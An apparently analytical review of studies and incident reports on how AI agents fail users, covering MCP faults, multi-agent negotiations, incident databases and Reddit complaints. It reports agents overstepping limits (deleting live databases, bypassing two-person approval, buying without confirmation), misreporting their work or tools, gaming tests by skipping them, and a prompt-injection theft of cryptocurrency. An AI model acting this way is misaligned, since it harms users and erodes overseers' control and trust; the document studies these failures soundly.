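The T-shirt run also shows that the critical-step rule can hide an earlier failure. Before the miscount, the agent had broken the shop's policy by giving out product information without first confirming who the customer was. Barke and colleagues present the run as an example of misread output. An operator who cared about privacy might be more concerned about the missing identity check, but the distribution of critical failures would not show it.

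### Faults in the tool connection

The T-shirt constraint assumes that the tool returned the right data. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, examine what happens when the connection to a tool is itself faulty. They studied MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Their evidence is bug reports, not traces. From 3,282 reports in public software projects, they identified 407 that concerned MCP and labelled them by hand, assigning 419 labels in all:

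- *Server and tools* (31.7%). A tool might receive the wrong type of data, or return a result too long for the model to take in.
- *Server and host* (28.6%). The host is the application that runs the model. In some cases, a server wrote its log messages into the channel meant for replies, and the host could not make sense of the mixture.
- *The server's own setup* (27.5%). Often the server could not start because other software was missing or incompatible.
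- *Documentation* (6.9%).
- *Ordinary programming mistakes* (5.3%).

These are faults rather than failures, and in a trace they could look like several AgentRx categories. A server that describes a tool's inputs wrongly could cause an invalid tool call, and one that cannot start would appear as a system fault. If a result arrived incomplete, someone reading the trace might well blame the agent for misreading it.

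Only 17 of the 419 labels concerned the language model, and three of those involved invented commands or content. Because the researchers set out to study server software, these counts do not show that models rarely cause failures.

Five labels describe tools that reported success but did not do what they were supposed to. If the lamp shop's payment tool had this fault, the trace would show a completed refund, and the assistant would accurately report what the tool had returned. A constraint that compared the assistant's message with the trace would not detect the failure, which would be visible only on Dana's bank statement.

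*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point. If two runs leave identical records but only one has departed from its goal, nobody who reads only the records can judge both correctly. Adding reviewers does not help if they all read the same record, so in Dana's case someone has to check with the bank.

Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed people who work on MCP software. Each type of fault in the survey had been encountered by at least some respondents. Two-thirds had encountered problems with how software handles a tool's response, the highest share for any type. The faults that respondents encountered most often also tended to be the most common in the bug reports (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be an identical order). The researchers collected more than 10,000 developers' addresses but received only 41 valid responses, so the exact percentages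 are uncertain.

### Agents with different owners

In MAST and AgentRx, all the agents in a run work for the same person or organisation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studies agents that each represent a different person or organisation, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Each agent has private documents, tools and instructions, and can communicate with the others only by message. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Its models, which include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are much newer than MAST's.

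The resulting scheme has 20 failure modes in four groups:

- *Discovery and delegation* (five modes). An agent does not find out what another can do, or fails to use its help.
- *Grounding and consistency* (five modes). An agent is wrong about what another has, or their final records disagree.
- *Verification* (four modes). An agent relies on a claim it has not checked, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
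- *Conduct and fidelity* (six modes). An agent acts against the interests of the party it represents, or breaks the rules of the exchange.

Whether agents contacted one another depended heavily on the wording of the task. When the task named the agent that held a missing document, the lead agent usually asked for it. Otherwise it often asked nobody, even though it had a directory of the other agents. In one legal task, a lead agent reported that a commitment letter was "not available for review", although another agent in the directory had it.

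An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities. One agent with web access told its colleagues it had none, because its built-in browsing tool had refused two requests. Another agent in the same position tried an ordinary command instead and found the answer. The first agent's claim could easily have ended the search, since its colleagues had no web access and nobody tested the claim.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another's factual claim against its source, although agents did sometimes redo calculations. In one scenario, a shopper's agent needed eight tents by a certain date. The merchant's agent had 40 in stock but insisted that only two were left. The shopper's agent asked about a public warehouse record that contradicted this, but the merchant's agent would not give stock figures or promise delivery, and the shopper's agent bought nothing. The researchers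 count this as detecting a contradiction without acting on it. That seems harsh, since a sensible person might also refuse to order from a seller who would not promise delivery.

When agents have separate owners, what counts as a failure also depends on whose standard is used. A negotiator that withholds information is being loyal to its owner, but a compliance agent that hides evidence has failed. In one dispute over a service outage, both sides agreed on a $24,000 credit and passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had revealed confidential details about the cause of the outage, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. The supplier therefore had reason to complain about its own agent, even though the customer got a good result.

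Software agents did much of the labelling, and people checked the labels that mattered most. The researchers claim only that these failures occur, and do not estimate how common they are.

### What failed runs leave out

Most of the traces come from benchmarks. Flash is closest to everyday use because it handles faults in live cloud services, but its users are engineers who follow a troubleshooting guide. Many of the models are also old. GPT-4o produced all the retail runs in AgentRx, and MAST's traces come from models in the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Current models may make some of these mistakes much less often, so the percentages are better evidence of how failures differ between settings than of how today's products behave.

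Real users are also mostly missing from these traces. A scripted shopper does not become suspicious, give up halfway or discover a week later that a refund never arrived. It also does not regret a task the agent completed, as the students did when an agent sent their email without asking. If a benchmark scored such a run as successful, a study of failed runs would leave it out.

Reading only failed runs makes it hard to tell which behaviours cause failure. Suppose an agent completes 80 tasks out of 100, and repeats steps in 10 of its 20 failed runs and 40 of its 80 successful ones. Repetition is equally common in both groups, but an operator who read only the failed runs couldn't see that. Stopping the agent from repeating itself might save some time without preventing any failures.

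*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares how often MAST's modes appear in failed and successful runs. Repeated steps, the most common mode in MAST, are common in both, while incorrect verification is a much stronger sign of failure. An operator with limited time would therefore probably do better to improve verification first, even though incorrect verification makes up a smaller share of MAST's labels than repeated steps do.

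## What incident reports show

Unlike most traces, incident reports cover failures that reached real people, and they often record what those people lost. They rarely include a trace, so a reader may learn little about how the failure happened.

### How a case gets into a database

Researchers draw mainly on three public collections of AI incidents. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, where submissions are reviewed by hand. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news stories automatically and is much larger. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) uses 7,027 entries from the Monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database.

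The three collections usually include a case because an AI system caused harm or controversy and somebody published an account of it. AIAAIC counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. If Dana gives up on her £40 and tells only her friends, none of the collections will include her case.

A typical entry gives a summary, a date, the companies that built and deployed the system, the people it harmed, and links to news coverage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 AIAAIC incidents with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in their titles, and found only six that appeared in both collections.

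### Four failures in use

In 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. According to the Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to the delivery service Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

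A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.

This failure probably began in interpretation and plan, with Operator treating a request to find eggs as a request to buy them. But Fowler had just allowed it to fill a basket to see the final price, so it might have gone through the checkout for the same reason and ordered the eggs by mistake. He could reconstruct only some of what happened. Either way, a check should have stopped the purchase, because OpenAI says Operator must ask for confirmation before buying anything. OpenAI admitted the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

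In the second case, a support bot gave a false answer. In April 2025, users of the AI coding assistant Cursor found that switching devices logged them out. When one of them contacted support, the bot, named "Sam", replied by email that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Cursor had no such policy, and the logouts came from a bug. The bot could have said that it didn't know the cause, or passed the question to staff. Customers had little reason to doubt an explanation from the company's own support address.

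The harm from the invented policy is less certain than the failure itself. Fortune mentions reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, while eWeek says that some threatened to. The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 1039* includes the phrase "Leading to Subscription Cancellations". A researcher who relied on titles would count lost customers, though the evidence might be only a few angry posts.

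The third case was a failure of checking. The consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report that contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trace these to a set of tools that used GPT-4o, and say an academic outside the firm identified the errors after publication. As at Cursor, the errors came from the model's answer. But Deloitte could have looked up every reference before it delivered the report, while Cursor's customers had no easy way to look up the company's real policy.

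The fourth case involves permissions. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve such a change. A source quoted by The Decoder called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

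Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

In both accounts, a fault occurred when the agent acted through its tools, because the system accepted a deletion that the agent should not have been able to make alone. The accounts differ on whether the agent's plan was also at fault. Deleting an environment is a drastic way to fix a bug, and the newspaper's sources treated Kiro's decision to do so as part of the failure, while Amazon considered only the access that made the deletion possible.

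The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) summarises both accounts and links to Amazon's statement. But one of its machine-assigned labels gives the main cause as "AI", so anyone who counted labels would treat a disputed cause as settled. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave out Amazon's denial and say the disruption was at least the second of its kind within months. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder reports a narrower reply, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

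Even a company's own records may not settle whether AI contributed to an incident. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a wider "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

### Twelve ways an interaction can fail

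Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a taxonomy from cases like these. They started with the 3,754 records that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database held in June 2026. They searched these by product name, tag and title, then removed duplicates, which left 950 candidates. They dropped 255 that did not involve an agent, had caused no actual failure or harm, or had not arisen between a system and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695 incidents.

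The study defines "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, smart speakers and image generators. Its search missed some eligible cases. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests that about 230 are missing in all. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the list of failure modes is probably more complete than the collection of incidents.

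The researchers derived the categories from 200 of the incidents, much as others have done with traces, and revised the definitions more than 16 times. Two of them then independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role. But both coders had helped write the definitions, so people who had only the written instructions might agree less often.

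The table gives the number of incidents with each failure mode. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each of the system's contributions, and high if the system led the work while the user only delegated it, approved proposals or observed the results.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 88 | 63 | 25 |
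| | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the system is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The system reaches further or does more than users understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
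| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it taking effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the system or transfer control to a person, and it does not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action, correct the output or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |
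| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from the system's role or the user's current wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission granted for one purpose gradually extends to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the system for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 49 | 5 |

An incident can have several failure modes and has about 1.6 on average. Boundary violation appears in 38% of incidents, unclear provenance in 32% and undetected failure in 22%.

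The taxonomy classifies what happened between people and a system, so failures of the same technical class can fall under different modes. It has no separate mode for hallucination or prompt injection. Of the hallucination cases, Wang, Zhu and colleagues use Cursor's bot to illustrate unclear agent role, because customers took it for a company representative, and Deloitte's report to illustrate undetected failure. They use a prompt injection attack to illustrate limited visibility. Someone used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent send about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, and nobody saw the queued instructions until the money had gone.

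No failure mode in this taxonomy covers an ambiguous request or a mistaken standing instruction. The shop assistant that correctly applied the wrong 30-day limit would fit only because of what happened afterward, perhaps Dana's inability to get the decision corrected.

The boundary violation category is especially broad. It includes Operator's egg purchase and the case of a student who asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional. The tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Many researchers would call that bias, so the 261 cases include more than agents exceeding their authority.

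### How autonomy changes a failure

The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, with a kappa of 0.95. All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but they often took different forms:

- *Failure goes undetected.* At low autonomy, the error usually sits in something a person could read, such as Deloitte's report. At high autonomy, it can spread through later work. Lovable, which builds websites, wrote an access check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.
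- *Insufficient control.* An Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty German flat, and its owner could not stop it from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who unplugged it. With more autonomy, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.
- *Intervention or handoff failure.* The companion chatbot Replika continued making sexual advances after users rejected them. An agent built on OpenClaw kept deleting a Meta director's emails after she sent stop commands from her phone. More than 200 were gone by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.
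- *No effective repair.* Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and a correction lasted three days. Another agent, while testing a booking system, removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and could not restore the place.

People usually have to correct something a low-autonomy system said or showed, but with a high-autonomy system they often have to correct something it did, possibly to a person who had never dealt with it. They may also have less time to react. Of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention, 54 involved high autonomy. In one of those 54, a coding agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds.

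The finding that every mode occurs at both levels is weaker than it sounds, because broad definitions make it easier to find examples at each level and some of the numbers are small. For instance, only five high-autonomy incidents involve dependency. In one, a driver had used Tesla's Autopilot for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

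Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the modes from a collection made up mostly of low-autonomy cases. If they had started with mostly autonomous systems, they might have divided the failures differently. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from the later years of a collection that covers 2016 to 2026, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

The differences in form have better support than the differences in counts, because readers can see them in the individual cases. The researchers draw no conclusions from differences in the counts, which seems right even where the counts are striking. For example, boundary violations make up about 38% of both low- and high-autonomy incidents, but journalists may well choose different kinds of story about a chatbot than about an autonomous agent.

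### Harm to people who never used the system

Other failures rank highest in a different selection of incidents from the same two databases. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) kept only the 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. For each, they recorded who suffered, up to two kinds of harm, and every "sociotechnical failure mode", their term for a technical or human problem that contributed most directly to the harm.

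They found 14 such modes. The table groups them by the stage at which each arises, with the number of incidents in brackets.

| Stage | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Design (112) | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor training data (25); resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation (118) | Hallucination (56); breaking the norms of the setting, for example by producing gibberish (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failed safety guardrails (13); poor common sense (2) |
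| Release (9) | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6); lack of clarity about what the system can do (3) |
| Use (301) | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23); disputes over whether anyone used AI at all (7) |

Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents. Many involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Some fraudsters used them to imitate company executives, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Undisclosed or unwelcome use means using AI where others expected human work. For example, magazines closed their online submissions because they received so many machine-written stories.

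Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to use the system. The most common harm was impersonation and identity theft, with 108 cases. Among people who did use the system, hallucination was the failure mode most often linked to harm.

A tool that makes a convincing fake for a fraudster has done what its user wanted, so it has not failed that user. The high figure for malicious use therefore matters to anyone concerned with harm, but it is weak evidence of how often AI systems fail their users. Wang, Zhu and colleagues have no failure mode for malicious use because they selected incidents in which the interaction itself had broken down. The most common "failure" in a database depends heavily on which incidents researchers include.

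Li and colleagues contrast their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues (2024), who studied 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. In those incidents, most harm was unintentional and fell on the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because older systems could not convincingly imitate someone's voice. But some of the difference may come from the method, since Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand.

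An incident can also require two failures, so that preventing either one would have prevented the harm. When lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, Li and colleagues recorded both hallucination and improper use, the latter because the lawyers had not checked the model's output. Deloitte's references would probably get both labels too.

Some of the recorded harm is hypothetical, because the researchers assumed the worst case when a report did not establish whether anyone had suffered. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down. The researchers assumed the decision was wrong and counted the incident as serious harm, although nobody had established that the dog could have recovered.

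### What happens afterwards

Popchanovska and colleagues take a different approach and classify the responses to incidents. Their taxonomy, which they first released in March 2026 and have since revised, has eight categories. Four come from an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risks, and cover governance, technical safeguards, operating procedures and transparency. They added four more after reading what organisations and authorities had reportedly done:

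- restricting or withdrawing a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial remedies and market restrictions
- avoidance and denial

The study used one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions that followed each incident. It found none in 2,803 articles and sorted nearly all the rest by type of response. Investigations were the most common type in all three databases. Courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database, and companies or others restricted a system in 20% to 25%. Avoidance or denial appeared in only 3% to 4%, which is probably too low because news articles rarely report that a company stayed silent.

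This classification can separate incidents that look alike in the other two schemes. For example, two failures began with a chatbot's false answer but differed in what it took to correct them. Cursor's bot told customers about a policy that did not exist, and a co-founder publicly corrected it. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused the refund, and he had to go to a tribunal. The airline argued there that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, because the bot was legally distinct from the company. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

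A response can receive a label in this taxonomy even if it did not happen as announced or did not work. OpenAI's promise of stricter confirmations after the egg purchase would count even if Operator later made the same mistake again. The boundaries between categories are also hard to apply. The written rules exclude a company from the denial category if it disputes technical claims while fixing the problem, so Amazon's statement about Kiro would probably not receive that label. But GPT-5-mini received only the names of the subcategories, without the rules. Two people working from the same names chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of 300 entries, although their agreement on individual labels was fairly high (kappa of 0.76).

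### What the record leaves out

The number of failures in an incident database depends on how many occur and what share of them people report. Suppose that in one year agents delete 100 live databases and journalists cover 20 of the deletions, while support bots misstate company policy a million times and journalists cover 10 of those errors. The incident database will then contain twice as many deletions as misstated policies. Incident databases don't include the share of failures that people report, so we can't use the counts above to estimate how often a failure happens in use.

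It is easier to guess which failures incident reports over-represent than by how much. Wang, Zhu and colleagues expect their sources to favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Failures that a company catches internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear. Li and colleagues think journalists probably over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find during testing. Workers who use AI without permission may hide its mistakes as well as their use of it.

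Both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, which makes gradual harm easy to miss. A person who slowly loses a skill because an assistant does the work has no single event to report. The 54 cases of dependency in the Carnegie Mellon collection may therefore be mostly those that ended suddenly enough to make the news.

Reports are especially poor at recording what a person could have done at the time. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, neither repository records how autonomously a system was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. The researchers had to infer autonomy from news stories, so they used only two levels. A system that needs approval for its whole plan and one that sends a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although the first gives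 its user a chance to prevent the mistake.

These gaps probably affect some failure modes more than others. Limited visibility is among the rarest, with 38 incidents, but it may be undercounted because a reporter covering a deleted database may never ask what was on the user's screen. Fowler's column is unusually informative because he was both the user and the reporter, and he noted when he left his computer and how he learned of the purchase. The summary of the Kiro outage does not indicate whether an engineer saw the deletion coming or had time to stop it.

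## What users report

Most failures are too minor to appear in a newspaper or an incident database. But a user who has spent a frustrating afternoon with an agent that kept failing to follow instructions may complain online, and researchers can collect these complaints.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Microsoft examined 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted the failures they found into seven groups. They named the taxonomy MANDATE, an acronym of the group names.

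### Failure as a broken expectation

MANDATE covers "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent acting for a user violates the user's expectations about how it should do the task. An agent that publishes code without asking has failed even if the code works, while a poor result counts as a failure only if the agent's conduct caused it. MANDATE excludes problems due only to a lack of ability, such as being unable to solve a programming problem, as well as outages, slow service and general complaints.

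Suppose Dana sends the lamp shop's assistant a photograph and asks which lamp is cracked. By this definition, the assistant has failed her if it says it has examined the photograph without opening it, but not if it tries and cannot tell which lamp is cracked.

The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 66% of developers complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". Many of those complaints would not count here, because this report leaves out problems caused by a lack of ability.

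The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from eight communities. The researchers read posts in each community until they had 15 that described a failure, and built a first list of categories from those 120. They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, search progressively larger samples for failures the list did not cover, which added six categories for a total of 23. GPT-5.1 then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts, less than 3% of the posts in the collection.

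To check the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. Averaged across categories, its precision was 0.95, meaning about 95% of the labels it assigned were right. Its recall was 0.66, so it found about two-thirds of the failures the researchers found. Recall over the whole collection may well be lower. The classifier had flagged 70 of the 95 posts, and the other 25 were a random sample. With failures in fewer than 3% of posts, that sample would contain perhaps one. The check therefore provides little evidence about posts the classifier missed entirely.

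### What the complaints are about

The table gives each group's share of the 6,623 instances, with the shares of its categories in brackets.

| Group | Share | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress (15.4%); uses far more time or money than the task warrants (9.1%); stops before the task is done (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction (13.0%); departs from the agreed plan or expected procedure (11.5%); makes a plan the user did not want (1.8%); keeps to a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) |
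| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports what it did (10.3%), the state of files or services (3.2%), which tools it has (3.1%) or what a source contains (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Works outside the task (7.5%); takes a consequential step without asking (4.2%); bypasses a security control (1.3%); asks when it should proceed (1.2%); acts outside its assigned role (0.8%); gives other agents too much work or power (0.6%) |
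| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds surer than it should (3.6%); gives in to a user who is wrong (1.4%); flatters or apologises too much (1.3%); judges its own work too kindly (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a check without achieving its purpose |

One user described an agent that got stuck in a loop, apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Another agent said it could not send email, although it was connected to the user's Gmail account. A third, asked to make failing software tests pass, marked the tests to be skipped.

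Complaints about agents that acted without asking outnumber complaints about those that asked too much by 276 to 81. The ratio is a poor guide to how often an agent should ask, because few people bother to post about one unnecessary question.

The mix also depends on who is posting. Two communities, one for Claude users and one for people who run models on their own computers, supplied 57% of the posts. Complaints about termination and resources were most common in the second group, perhaps because agents get stuck more easily on smaller machines. The researchers also looked for communities about writing, research and office work, but found only tiny, mostly inactive ones. MANDATE therefore mainly describes programmers' experience, and a customer like Dana would probably never post in these communities.

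### Changes over 18 months

Adherence failures fell from 31.4% of instances in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026. The share of failures involving termination and resources rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, though less steadily than adherence failures fell. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them longer tasks, with more opportunities to waste time and money.

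This is plausible, but the figures are shares of complaints. If complaints about endless running doubled and everything else stayed the same, the share about adherence would fall even though agents followed instructions no better than before.

Records of people at work show a different trend. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own progress in 23%. Both shares grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell.

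The studies disagree partly because their categories differ. Tang and colleagues have no category for an agent that keeps running without making progress, so a rise in that problem could not lower the shares of their other categories. The threshold for complaining also differs, since a developer can object in one line to a small breach but would probably write a post only about a worse one. And because episodes became rarer overall, broken constraints could have become less frequent per message even as their share grew. The fall on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that agents now follow instructions.

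In about 90% of the episodes in the session records, the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, for example when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. That number is low partly because the developers were vigilant. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in more than 90% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

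### Failures in the set-up

People who run a model themselves are both user and operator, and they report many faults that MANDATE leaves out. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 failures of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reports came from the public bug trackers of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families, up to April 2025. The researchers searched 5,302 reports for words such as "crash" and "unexpected", then read the matches and discarded questions, feature requests and duplicates. Two people labelled each remaining case independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.92.

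| Cause | Crash | Wrong or garbled output | Hang or slow running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: incompatible software, too little memory, trouble sharing work between processors | 227 | 69 | 24 | 320 |
| User's configuration or commands | 104 | 70 | 7 | 181 |
| Bugs in the model's software | 35 | 63 | 3 | 101 |
| Damaged files or number formats | 46 | 37 | 0 | 83 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
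| Total | 431 | 239 | 35 | 705 |

Crashes make up 61% of the failures, and 71% of all failures trace to the environment or the user's configuration. In one case, somebody tried to load a model saved for two processors onto one. In another, a model ran six to seven times slower inside a software container than outside it because the container held a faulty version of a library.

The column for wrong or garbled output is the most useful for locating failures. More than half of those 239 cases also came from the environment or configuration. For example, the component that splits text into chunks for a model became incompatible with the program serving the model after an update, so the output was malformed. A user who saw only the output might well have blamed the model.

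As the models matured, crashes fell from 81% of reported failures for Llama 2 to 62% for Llama 3, while wrong or garbled output rose from 14% to 29%. Yu and colleagues think that once people can get a model running, they notice subtler problems.

Most people use a model that a company hosts, so they never deal with the processors or the libraries, but they still meet faults in the software around the model. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang and Uddin, 2026) covers more than 3,800 bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The most common symptoms were errors in the connection to the model's service (18.3%), problems with the terminal window (14%) and failed commands (12.7%).

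People tend to take a complaint to whoever might act on it, which probably explains part of the contrast between bug trackers and Reddit. The maintainers of a bug tracker can fix a crash, but they can do little for a user whose agent once ignored a plan.

### What users remember

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026 to find out how many had encountered each MANDATE failure. Almost half were software engineers and about a third were researchers.

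Each participant first described a time when an agent had let them down. The survey then showed them five of the 23 categories, each with a definition and a story of about 150 words that GPT-5.1 had written from real posts. For each category, participants said whether it had happened to them, how serious it was or would be, and how easy it was or would be to notice.

Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure unprompted, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. When shown the stories, people reported experiencing failures in all 23. Of the 16 people asked about flattery and excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

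The researchers take this as evidence that people forget the range of failures they have experienced. That may be true, but the opening question asked for only one occasion, so 36 anecdotes could easily miss nine categories even if everyone remembered perfectly. The stories may also have led some people to think they recognised a failure they had never quite had.

How often people recalled a category of failure unaided was almost uncorrelated with how many had experienced it (rank correlation −0.06), and so was the category's rank on Reddit (0.03). With only 23 categories, the true correlations could be as strong as about 0.4 in either direction, but a close match is very unlikely. The measures also differ in kind, because someone who has met a failure once counts the same in the survey as someone who meets it daily.

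The most widely experienced failures were social. Of the 17 people asked, 15 had experienced a system giving in to a user who was wrong, and 13 had experienced unwarranted confidence. The least common failures were bypassed security controls (5 of 17), deceptive optimisation (4 of 17) and exposed information (1 of 14).

Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the individual figures are rough. For instance, 11 of 17 (65%) had encountered an agent that kept running without making progress, but the true figure among similar users could be from about 40% to 85%.

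### Serious and hard to notice

Participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. On a scale from 1 to 5, severity averaged 4.24 for bypassed security controls, 4.14 for exposed information, and 1.83 for an agent misdescribing its own tools.

Part of this pattern may come from who did the rating. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who were imagining it, and most people who rated the rarest failures were imagining them. But experience changed severity ratings by less than one point on average, while ratings differed by up to 2.4 points between categories, so experience cannot explain most of the pattern.

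A harder problem is that users can't report failures they never noticed. If an agent switches off a security check and nothing bad follows, its user will tick "no". Few users in the survey reported bypassed security controls, which could mean that agents seldom bypass them or that users seldom find out.

Experiments can show which failures users notice because the researchers know where the failures are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect.

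In interviews before the experiment, some people said they checked an agent's work less after it had done well for a while. One said that an AI system's reference to an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". So a visible failure can make a user more likely to catch the next one, at least for a time.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) estimates how many failures draw no complaint. A language model reviewed 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

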